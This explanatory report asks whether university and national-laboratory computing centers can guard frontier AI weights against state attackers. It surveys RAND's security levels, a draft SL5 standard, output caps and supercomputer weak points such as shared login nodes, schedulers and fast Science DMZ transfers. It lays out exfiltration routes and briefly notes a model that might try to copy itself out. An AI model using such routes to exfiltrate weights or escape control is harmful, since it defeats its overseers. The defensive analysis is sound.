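# Can university and national-laboratory computing centers protect frontier AI weights from state attackers?

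## Model weights, state attackers and the facilities that might host the weights

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers arrive at these numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialized chips. The companies that develop most frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send questions and receive answers. Scientists need more access than that to study a model's internal workings or test it without relying on its developer. One proposal is to place a copy of the weights in a university supercomputing center or a government laboratory, where outside researchers already share large machines. The copy's security would then depend on the host's, and foreign intelligence services are among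 those with a reason to steal it.

### A model in a file

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases its V4-Pro model for free as dozens of files, most of them 13.9 gigabytes, and a short command starts the model on a suitable server. Another open Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It fits on a portable drive, and copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 21 minutes. Developers of closed models rarely publish file sizes, but the US research organization RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, also put frontier models in the range of terabytes.

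Model weights are worth stealing because developers spend nearly all the money before the weights file exists. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs and the costs of the data collection and research behind the models. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the files themselves. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs servers with well over a terabyte of fast memory, which would stop many lone thieves but hardly any states.

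*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, compares the theft of weights with the theft of research ideas. A stolen training method is useful only to an organization with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas a thief can use stolen weights immediately and train them further for new purposes.

That further training is one reason why developers fear theft more than ordinary misuse. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to make the highest level of security available to US AI companies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The loss is also permanent, because a company cannot recall or alter a copy on someone else's disk the way it can cancel a stolen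 password. By RAND's count, developers have permanently lost control of a leading model once, and perhaps twice. The two cases are a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

The file's size helps the defender somewhat. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a bulk copy would show up as unusual traffic. At one megabyte a second, 1.56 terabytes would take 18 days to send out over the network, though the limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

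### Why researchers want the weights outside the developer

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each candidate next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access gives access to everything, including the activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and the gradients (how a change in each weight would change the result). Most outside evaluators still work with black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

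Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity, so prompts and answers are not enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some of this work, and some research on making models behave as intended, requires direct access to the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) goes further, arguing that current closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research, evaluation and comparison with other models because their makers disclose too little to support reliable conclusions.

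A model that declines to help with a dangerous experiment may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and have learned to refuse. Prompting alone often cannot distinguish these cases. In a fine-tuning study, an evaluator can remove the refusals by retraining the model on suitable examples, then test its capabilities. This gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model could do for a malicious user. Charnock and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal states revealed dangerous capabilities that prompting had not brought out at all.

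Independent evaluators also want time and a version of the model that doesn't change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Other scientists can repeat an evaluation only if the same version stays available after the developer replaces it.

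None of this requires the weights to move. Researchers can run many white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of another option, in which the organization OpenMined placed an Anthropic model and a secret biology test set from the UK AI Safety Institute together in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The institute could not copy the model, Anthropic could not read the questions, and each side could veto any computation. Doing the same for the largest models would still take significant engineering.

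The case for an outside host is mostly about who controls researchers' access to the model. A developer that owns the machine decides which researchers can use it, for how long and on which version of the model, and it has to spare staff to supervise them. A public host could keep an old model running for years and admit scientists whose findings the developer might not like.

Developers, however, fear theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defense research institute RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes developers who restrict access for security reasons and evaluators who cannot do their work properly as a result. It also calls exploitation of an evaluator's access by criminals or state-backed attackers a material risk. Google, which has its own frontier weights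 to protect, supported the project, but the worry is still reasonable. Keeping a copy at a second site adds to the worry. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route, since a thief who finds one does not need to break into the developer.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

How secure a host must be depends on who might attack it. RAND built a scale for judging this from interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), roughly the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with the security level (SL) meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

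| Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Example | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money and much better access | A major criminal hacking group | SL3 |
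| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical break-ins, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest | SL5 |

RAND's claims about the security levels become more tentative toward the top. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 should likely stop "most standard operations" by leading cyber powers. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those powers' top-priority operations.

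State attackers fall into two classes, and the higher class has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the lower. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so such a state could use one against a supercomputing center even if the center were not an especially high priority. The budgets also overstate the marginal cost of an attack, because intelligence services reuse tools and footholds they have already paid for.

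SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates of the security needed against the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and the lower security levels, but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public records cannot resolve this disagreement, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public.

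RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and puts them in OC3 with criminal groups, because a robust defense against either costs about the same. It has in mind someone like a disgruntled employee, who has few resources but a great deal of access. An employee whom a foreign service has bribed, blackmailed or planted is harder to defend against. Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it, so a state can combine an insider's access with a hundred specialists who tell that insider what to take and how to avoid notice. It therefore seems right to count a recruited insider as part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, and to conclude that a host at SL3 has no assurance against one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about research secrets rather than weights, similarly discuss planted employees at the fourth and fifth levels, and they describe even the use of security-cleared staff as an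 imperfect defense.

### Four kinds of host

The candidates differ in who owns them, whom they serve and how they connect to the outside world.

- A university supercomputing center, such as the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin, belongs to a university and depends heavily on public research money. Scientists from many institutions use it, and they sign in over the internet through a login node, the machine on which users prepare their work and submit it.
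- An open-science national laboratory, such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, belongs to the US Department of Energy, which pays a contractor to run it. Its unclassified supercomputers serve researchers from universities, companies and other countries, and most of them also connect over the internet.
- A classified system at a weapons laboratory, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, also belongs to the Department of Energy and also has a contractor as operator. Security-cleared staff use it, mainly for work on nuclear weapons, and it has no connection to the internet.
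- A government classified cloud is a group of data centers that a commercial provider such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for US intelligence and defense agencies. Cleared officials and contractors reach it over classified networks that the government keeps separate from the public internet.

Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, has already received frontier weights. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought it the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to the essay *The classified frontier* (2026). The weights had to be carried in because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer is air-gapped, with no network link to the outside. The delivery shows that a developer will hand its weights to a government host under some conditions. This arrangement is less useful to university scientists who want to study the weights,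 because only people with a clearance can use a machine of this kind.

### What the host would have to do

The question is whether any of these facilities can stop a determined state from stealing the weights for as long as the model matters, while outside researchers still use it. The state's determination, the length of time and the outside access each make this harder.

A determined state means at least an OC4 operation, and an OC5 operation if the model ranks among that state's few most wanted targets.

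A model's weights need protection until equally capable weights are free to download. RAND makes the related point that there is no benefit in guarding copies of a model its developer has released to the public. Until then, the host must defeat every attempt at theft, since one success is enough for the attacker. If a host had a 95 percent chance of defeating any single operation, its chance of defeating ten independent operations would be about 60 percent. A short period of value gives the host only limited protection, because a state can break into a facility years before any weights arrive and wait.

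The weights can't simply be kept on a disk in a vault, because outside researchers continue to use them. In white-box research, people from other institutions have accounts on the system, run programs close to the weights and take results home. Weights could leave through any of those accounts, programs or result files.

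## What stopping a state attacker requires

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including cracking passwords, staging an armed break-in and using a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer. Its experts estimated which class of attacker could use each one, and RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the security level where it becomes necessary. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals but within reach of states. In one of the eight, the attacker trains someone who then applies for a job at the target. Against an ordinary technology company, the experts gave a standard state operation (OC4) a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding this way, and a top-priority operation (OC5) more than 80 percent.

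A computing center's overall security level is that of its weakest part, because strong defenses against one method of attack do little against the others. A center with flawless network security could still lose the weights to someone who walks in through the loading dock.

### RAND's measures, level by level

At SL3, the host keeps the weights in a few central locations, on machines it shares with no other organization. Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space. Even authorized users never read the weight files directly. They can call functions that the security team has checked, run their own code on a machine with a strict limit on total output, or work on an isolated network in a room where no electronic device goes in or out. Many existing research workflows break the rule against direct access, as RAND acknowledges, because popular interpretability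 software gives its user the full weights.

RAND suggests an output limit of 1 percent of the weights' size a year, which is 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a ceiling of, for example, 50 accounts. These figures are inconsistent, because someone who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 GB a year, more than half the model. Staying within 1 percent would limit each account to about 17 MB a month.

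SL4 assumes an attacker with a stock of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Any program might have such a flaw, so RAND moves the most important controls into hardware. Cables of limited capacity restrict how much data can leave. One-way links carry the security logs to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. Simple special-purpose chips handle every request from outside, because they can't run an attacker's program. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted while the machine uses them and lets only audited, signed code work with them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored it, but the versions available on AI chips in 2024 gave no protection against physical attack.

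For SL4, RAND also calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected machines. Taken literally, this policy excludes visiting researchers unless the host vets and supervises them like its own staff.

SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. The first is on a completely isolated network. Staff rarely carry data out of it, and only after several people approve, on small encrypted media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The second is in a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing the weights. Similar hardware already protects the master keys of internet security. RAND considered this approach far more robust than its other proposals, but knew of no device that could do it for an AI model.

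| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the weights | A few central locations, on unshared machines | A physically separate server, room or data center with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or a tamperproof device |
| Suggested output limit | 1 percent of the weights a year, for users who run their own code | 5 percent a year over all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month by any route, after review |
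| Guarding | Hourly checks for intruders, monthly searches for hidden devices | Human and electronic guards; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards; nobody works alone; weekly inspection of devices |
| Software | Critical updates within seven days on production systems | Only applications that have passed a security review | Built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state attackers | The same, with a dedicated group that hunts for unknown flaws |
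| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

The SL5 output limit is oddly looser than the SL4 limit. At 50 GB a month, an attacker could take a one-terabyte model in 20 months, compared with 20 years under the SL4 limit. RAND evidently relies on the isolation and the reviewers at SL5, and uses the monthly limit as a secondary safeguard.

An independent layer should hold even if every other layer has failed. Suppose a state operation has a 50 percent chance of breaking any single layer. It then gets through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers about 6 percent and eight layers about 0.4 percent. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, which they would not if one administrator controlled several of them or if several relied on the same flawed chip.

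RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that slow down ordinary work. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND's own SL3 figures are looser, at 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. A national research facility with hundreds of users would struggle to meet any of these limits unless most users only sent prompts.

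### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

In March, the task force that Thiergart co-leads published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which turns RAND's top security level into more detailed rules. Contributors included the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

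The draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, an operation with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is written for an AI company close to automating its own research. A center hosting an older model would be a less valuable target than such a company, but one hosting the newest model could not assume this. The draft also treats the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, though it does not yet include measures specific to that risk.

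The protected network is air-gapped but can span several sites joined by encrypted links. It contains the weight enclaves, isolated sections that hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including the systems for fine-tuning and interpretability. Each enclave stays within one building, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, which rules out interactive coding.

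A scientist could not sign in to this network from a university office, even to send the model a prompt. The scientist would have to travel to an approved site, because every point of access must meet the same building rules as the rooms that house the machines.

Those building rules come from the US standards for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell that blocks sound, and pipes and air ducts must not weaken it. The rules forbid windows except where a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorized person inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall of running computers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule. Thiergart and colleagues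 expect that AI data centers may need additions to these standards.

Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on what they are processing, and a nearby receiver can pick them up. Governments call both the problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. RAND cites a 2016 experiment that extracted an encryption key from a PC's emissions. A short key is probably a more practical target than the weights, since leaks of this kind carry little data. The draft requires radio shielding around the whole protected area and special conditioning of the power supply, so that nobody can read the computers' activity from the power lines. Machines that process the weights also need shielded racks that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

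All traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other should still protect the data. Cables that carry enclave traffic outside the protected shell must also run through hardened conduit with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection, so the supply-chain rules require the operator to keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and pass the same requirements down to subcontractors. The operator must also inspect critical parts for tampering and counterfeits (X-rays are one suggested method) and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery.

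Thiergart and colleagues would treat outside data with the same suspicion, holding it in a physically separate staging area until it has passed screening for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. A research host would have to do this screening constantly, because visiting scientists bring their own test sets and prompts.

### A hardware cap on outbound data

In case an attacker gets past all these barriers unnoticed, the draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit doesn't apply to incoming data, so new models and datasets can still enter quickly.

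The time to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 100 gigabits a second, a speed a large data center needs for ordinary work, can copy the model in 80 seconds. At 1 MB a second, copying takes about 12 days, and at 10 kB a second, about three years.

But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which halves the file in this example. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and stealing even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full model.

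| Outbound limit | Full copy (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth of the model (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 MB a second | 12 days | 6 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kB a second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 116 days |
| 1.6 kB a second (RAND's 5 percent a year) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

Under RAND's cautious assumption, a limit of 10 kB a second protects the model for less than four months. That may be too short for a frontier model. A host that wants two years of protection needs a limit of about 1.6 kB a second.

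Such a low limit works only if the outputs that researchers need are far smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a facility needs other controls where the assumption fails. It holds well for text. English takes about six bytes a word, so 10 kB a second allows about 1,600 words a second, enough for a large group of people reading a model's answers.

It does not hold for some white-box research. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for every token. A full record of its internal activity is then 2 MB per token, which takes more than three minutes to send at 10 kB a second. The record for half a million tokens, the length of a few novels, would be as large as the weights. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the enclave and take out only the results, as the draft recommends.

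Some of RAND's experts called output limits an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly disturb legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind, since a limit that a chat user never notices could stop an interpretability project. The critics are partly right about effectiveness, because a thief can train a new model on the original's answers, and limiting the rate of output doesn't prevent this as long as answers are allowed to leave the center.

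### Encryption after the warning of December 2026

The security of links between sites, and of any drive used to move weights, depends on encryption. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The offices added that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers.

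Officials have not published the discoveries. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods but does not say that anyone has broken them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after receiving a briefing that readers should assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, though they too advised moving quickly to new algorithms.

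Two computers use public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves to agree on a secret key over an open line, and software makers use them to sign programs. A cipher such as AES normally protects files on a disk, using the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt them. The details that have come out point to public-key methods and do not settle whether ciphers like AES are affected. Stored weights are therefore probably safe for now, provided that their key never depended on RSA or elliptic curves.

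Links between sites are more exposed. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An intelligence service that recorded the transfer of a model today could cheaply store the terabyte of data until it could decrypt it. The weights would be useful only if the service broke the encryption before equally capable ones became free to download, which may leave it a few years at most. Research secrets and passwords in the same traffic could stay valuable for longer.

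Using two encryption devices from different makers protects against a mistake in one maker's product, but if both devices use the same public-key method, a mathematical discovery could defeat both at once. The draft standard requires different suppliers but does not explicitly require different algorithms. A host could reduce the risk by carrying secret keys between its sites by hand, so that the link does not depend on public-key methods.

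Even inside a single building, a weight enclave relies on digital signatures. It runs only signed code, and its AI chips accept only firmware whose signature matches a key built in at the factory. An attacker who could forge signatures might make a malicious program look approved. The NSA warned that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement, and chips with permanent keys are an obvious example.

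Days before the warning, Anthropic published a possible attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in part of the field. The NSA left its lattice standards unchanged. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than confidence in any one algorithm. Doubt about the algorithms is also a strong reason for a center that hosts frontier weights to keep each model in one building and send as little as possible over long-distance links.

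### What remains unsettled

Thiergart and colleagues had doubts about those links before the NSA's warning, asking whether any number of encryption devices can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state. They also don't give a number for the outbound limit, so the calculations above show what a limit could do, not what the standard requires. They haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether the shielded racks need the full 100 decibels. The answers could considerably change a facility's design and price.

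Screening outside data is an even weaker point, because the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, according to the draft. Under the draft, an organization's own security chief can also approve its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. The same question would apply to a university that certified itself.

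RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The 2026 draft standard describes progress toward it but reports that commercial AI chips still lack some of the necessary protections. Even meeting every rule would not prove a facility safe against a top-priority operation. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation.

Past breaches support this caution. RAND's examples of severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program, all of which had invested heavily in security. In Iran, the Stuxnet malware sabotaged equipment at a site without an internet connection. RAND cites reports that it got in through hacked suppliers and with the help of a recruited insider. Disconnecting a site from the internet removes an attacker's easiest route, but people and equipment still have to enter and leave.

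RAND expects that SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. For example, government bodies and their contractors can obtain NSA-certified encryption devices and use a program of vetted chip manufacturers, but according to the draft, private companies generally need government cooperation for either. A university would need that cooperation too, whereas a national laboratory already works for the government.

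## How research computing centers are run, and what their security rules ask

RAND's higher security levels depend on few users, approved code and slow connections out of the building. A research computing center has many users, lets them write their own code and gives them fast connections for moving very large files. Its security rules developed around these practices, and a center can follow them carefully and still not be ready for a state attacker.

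The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US civilian agencies, set up a working group on supercomputers in 2016. Its members include staff of Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. In *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) divide a supercomputer into four zones:

- The access zone contains the login nodes and the data transfer nodes, which are machines for moving files in and out. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
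- The management zone runs the software that controls everything else. Only administrators may sign in to it.
- The computing zone contains the compute nodes that do the calculations, from a few to tens of thousands of them.
- The data storage zone holds users' files, often several petabytes (thousands of terabytes), on disks that the compute nodes share.

### One job's path through the machine

Suppose a researcher at a state university wants to record the internal activity of a freely downloadable model, using a supercomputer in another state, and first has to sign in. Some centers issue their own accounts, while many research services accept federated sign-in, where the service sends the researcher to the home university's sign-in page. The university checks the password and sends the service a signed message confirming who the researcher is. Globus, a file-transfer service that many research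 centers use, supports federated sign-in, as Abhinit, Addleman and colleagues (2022) note in *Science DMZ*. They wrote it for Trusted CI, a cybersecurity center that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds to help research projects.

Federated sign-in gives researchers one fewer password to reuse or lose, but the center no longer directly controls how their identities are verified. An attacker who takes over an account at a poorly defended university can log in to the center as a legitimate user, unless the center also requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

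The researcher starts on a login node, a computer shared with everyone else who is signed in, and uses it to write scripts, fetch software and run small tests. According to Guo and colleagues, users there can see each other's commands and submitted jobs, and one user can sometimes connect through a network port that another has opened. The software is also a risk, because research programs rely on long chains of other people's code. One data-mining package depends on 150 other pieces of software, and an attacker who corrupts any of them can run code under the researcher's account.

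The researcher then asks for, say, 16 compute nodes for six hours. A program called the scheduler queues the request, picks the nodes and starts the job under the researcher's identity. Because it does this for every user, it needs broad privileges, which weakens the separation between ordinary users and administrators. Someone who compromises the scheduler could act as any user. In some configurations, someone with administrator rights on one compute node also has them on every other system in the machine.

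The compute nodes run the researcher's own code, which probably nobody at the center has read. The nodes exchange data by reading each other's memory directly, which is very fast but bypasses the operating system and its security checks. The previous user's job may have left data in the memory of the AI chips, so Guo and colleagues recommend resetting the chips or restarting the node between jobs, though they add that centers must balance this against keeping the machine busy. If the previous job used a closed model, the leftover data could include parts of its weights.

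The job reads the model from the shared file system and writes its results there. At this step, the center gives up protection attached to the data itself. File permissions, which mark who may read each file, are often almost the only barrier between users. The computer requesting a file, not the storage system, enforces these permissions, so a rogue computer that attaches to the file system has complete control over everyone's files. Encrypting the whole file system doesn't separate users from one another. Giving each user a separate key would, and it would keep out even administrators, but separate keys are harder to manage.

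Finally, the researcher sends the results home through a data transfer node. A record of a large model's internal activity can easily reach a terabyte, and Abhinit and colleagues consider a terabyte an hour a reasonable speed for a well-tuned connection of 10 gigabits a second. The center has given up control over how much data leaves, whereas Anthropic's servers are rate-limited. A thief at the center could copy a frontier model in an hour or two, and the traffic would look like an ordinary research transfer.

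### The fast path around the firewall

These transfers run over a part of the network called a Science DMZ. In networking, a DMZ, or demilitarized zone, is an area between an organization's internal network and the internet. Engineers at ESnet, the Department of Energy's network for its laboratories, developed the Science DMZ after finding that many researchers had given up on sending data over networks. ESnet (2011) complained in a set of slides that "security blocks scientists at every turn".

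The trouble came largely from firewalls, devices that inspect traffic and block whatever the rules forbid. Dart, Rotman and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Science DMZ* that many firewalls divide their work among several slow processors. This suits an office, where thousands of people send small messages. A scientific transfer arrives in bursts close to the full speed of the line, the firewall's small memory fills up, and it drops some of the packets (the pieces into which computers divide data for sending). The usual internet protocol, TCP, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down sharply. A standard formula gives the highest speed it can reach:

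speed ≤ (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × (1 ÷ √loss rate)

In 2012 a failing part in an ESnet router dropped one packet in 22,000. For 9,000-byte packets and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, which is typical of a long-distance connection within the United States, the formula gives a maximum of 214 megabits a second, about 2 percent of a 10-gigabit line's capacity. For a round trip of one millisecond, the maximum is above 10 gigabits a second, so a user on the same campus would not notice the loss.

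A Science DMZ avoids the firewall by putting the data transfer nodes at the edge of the campus network, next to the router that connects it to the outside. The router filters traffic using a list of permitted addresses and ports, and intrusion detection software monitors it for anything unexpected. The transfer nodes run very few programs, which leaves an attacker fewer flaws to exploit.

Dart and colleagues argue that a firewall would add little to this. To let a file transfer through, a firewall administrator asks for the addresses and ports at both ends and then permits that traffic without inspecting its contents. A router can apply the same rule at full speed. Abhinit and colleagues agree, adding that firewalls fast enough for these transfers cost more than most research budgets allow and that the better monitoring tools need specialized staff.

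The gains in speed were large. The US weather agency NOAA wanted to bring 170 terabytes of past forecasts from a supercomputing center in California to its laboratory in Colorado. Behind NOAA's firewall the data arrived at 1 to 2 MB a second, which would have taken about three to five years. Over a new path without the firewall, a test transfer ran at 395 MB a second, fast enough to finish in five days. The case of Pennsylvania State University is less clear, because engineers there made outbound transfers about 12 times faster by turning off a single firewall feature that was interfering with TCP. At least some of the slowdown that scientists blamed on security therefore came from bad settings. The design's inventors chose both success stories in 2013, and the examples don't show how much a modern firewall would slow transfers.

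The case for a Science DMZ seems sound against ordinary criminals, but it is weaker against a state. An attacker who has taken over a collaborating university's server already has a permitted address, and the monitoring software treats a large transfer by a known user to a known partner as normal. A better firewall would not solve the problem, because the network's speed is itself dangerous. Even the rate that NOAA found unusably slow is 100 to 200 times an enclave limit of 10 kB a second. A center could keep its Science DMZ for everyone else, but a weight enclave would have to stay disconnected from it.

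### What the "moderate" baseline asks

Federal agencies choose security measures, called controls, from a NIST catalog. They rate each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a failure would do, and each rating has a standard set of controls, called a baseline. A moderate rating means a failure would do serious harm, and a high rating means the harm would be severe or catastrophic.

In May 2026 Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) completed an "overlay" that adapts the moderate baseline to supercomputers. It tailors 60 controls, adding guidance or discussion to each. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), lists 288 controls, so the other 228 apply unchanged. These include demanding requirements, such as screening staff, controlling entry to the building, checking suppliers and preparing for incidents. The table compares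 the ordinary requirement for four of the tailored controls with the draft's advice for supercomputers.

| Control | What the baseline asks | What the draft overlay accepts | What this leaves open to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software, CM-7(5) | Run only programs on an approved list | Users may run their own software where the center's mission allows it, since a complete list may be impractical | Anyone with a stolen account can bring custom tools |
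| Encryption in transit, SC-8(1) | Encrypt data while it travels | Full encryption outside the machine; private networks without encryption may be enough inside it | Someone who gets onto an internal network can read weights on their way from storage to the compute nodes |
| Repeated sign-in, IA-11 | Make users prove their identity again at set times or events | Centers often set the time to infinity, though administrators must still sign in again | A hijacked session stays useful for as long as it lasts |
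| Malware protection, SI-3 | Scan files as they arrive and at regular intervals | Centers may adapt scanning where it slows the machine, and regular scans of large file systems are often infeasible | Malware can sit unnoticed among petabytes of files |

Each exception has a sensible reason. Forcing a user to sign in again could interrupt a calculation that has been running for days. Most scientific programs change constantly, so a list of approved software would be out of date within hours. In the slides *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, Guo (2024) reported that supercomputer operators had called it "impossible" to account for all software and unreasonable to ban software that users install. The overlay largely accommodates both objections.

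The draft also advises centers to keep the most detailed logs in the management zone, then the access zone, and to give computing and storage lower priority. This order is reasonable for most attacks, because an intruder usually has to enter through the access zone and wants the powers of the management zone. But the weights would be in the storage and computing zones, where the logs would be least detailed. Long jobs can also delay security updates past the center's own deadline, and RAND asks for critical updates within seven days even at SL3.

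The draft's 288 controls leave out some protections against states that are in NIST's full catalog, such as hiring experts to attack a system as a test, requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, preventing exfiltration and limiting electromagnetic leaks. A center could therefore meet the whole baseline without capping how much data a user takes out. This is not a flaw in the overlay, which Guo and colleagues present as a starting point that centers can extend. NIST also writes such guidelines for ordinary federal systems, and they apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve.

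Many universities don't have to meet even this baseline. Government-owned supercomputers must meet NIST's controls and undergo audits, but as of April 2024 NSF-funded ones had no formal compliance requirement, according to Guo. NSF preferred to encourage good security rather than require and audit it. Some data, such as patient records, come with their own rules, but a private company's model weights would be governed by its contract with the university.

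### The case for open science

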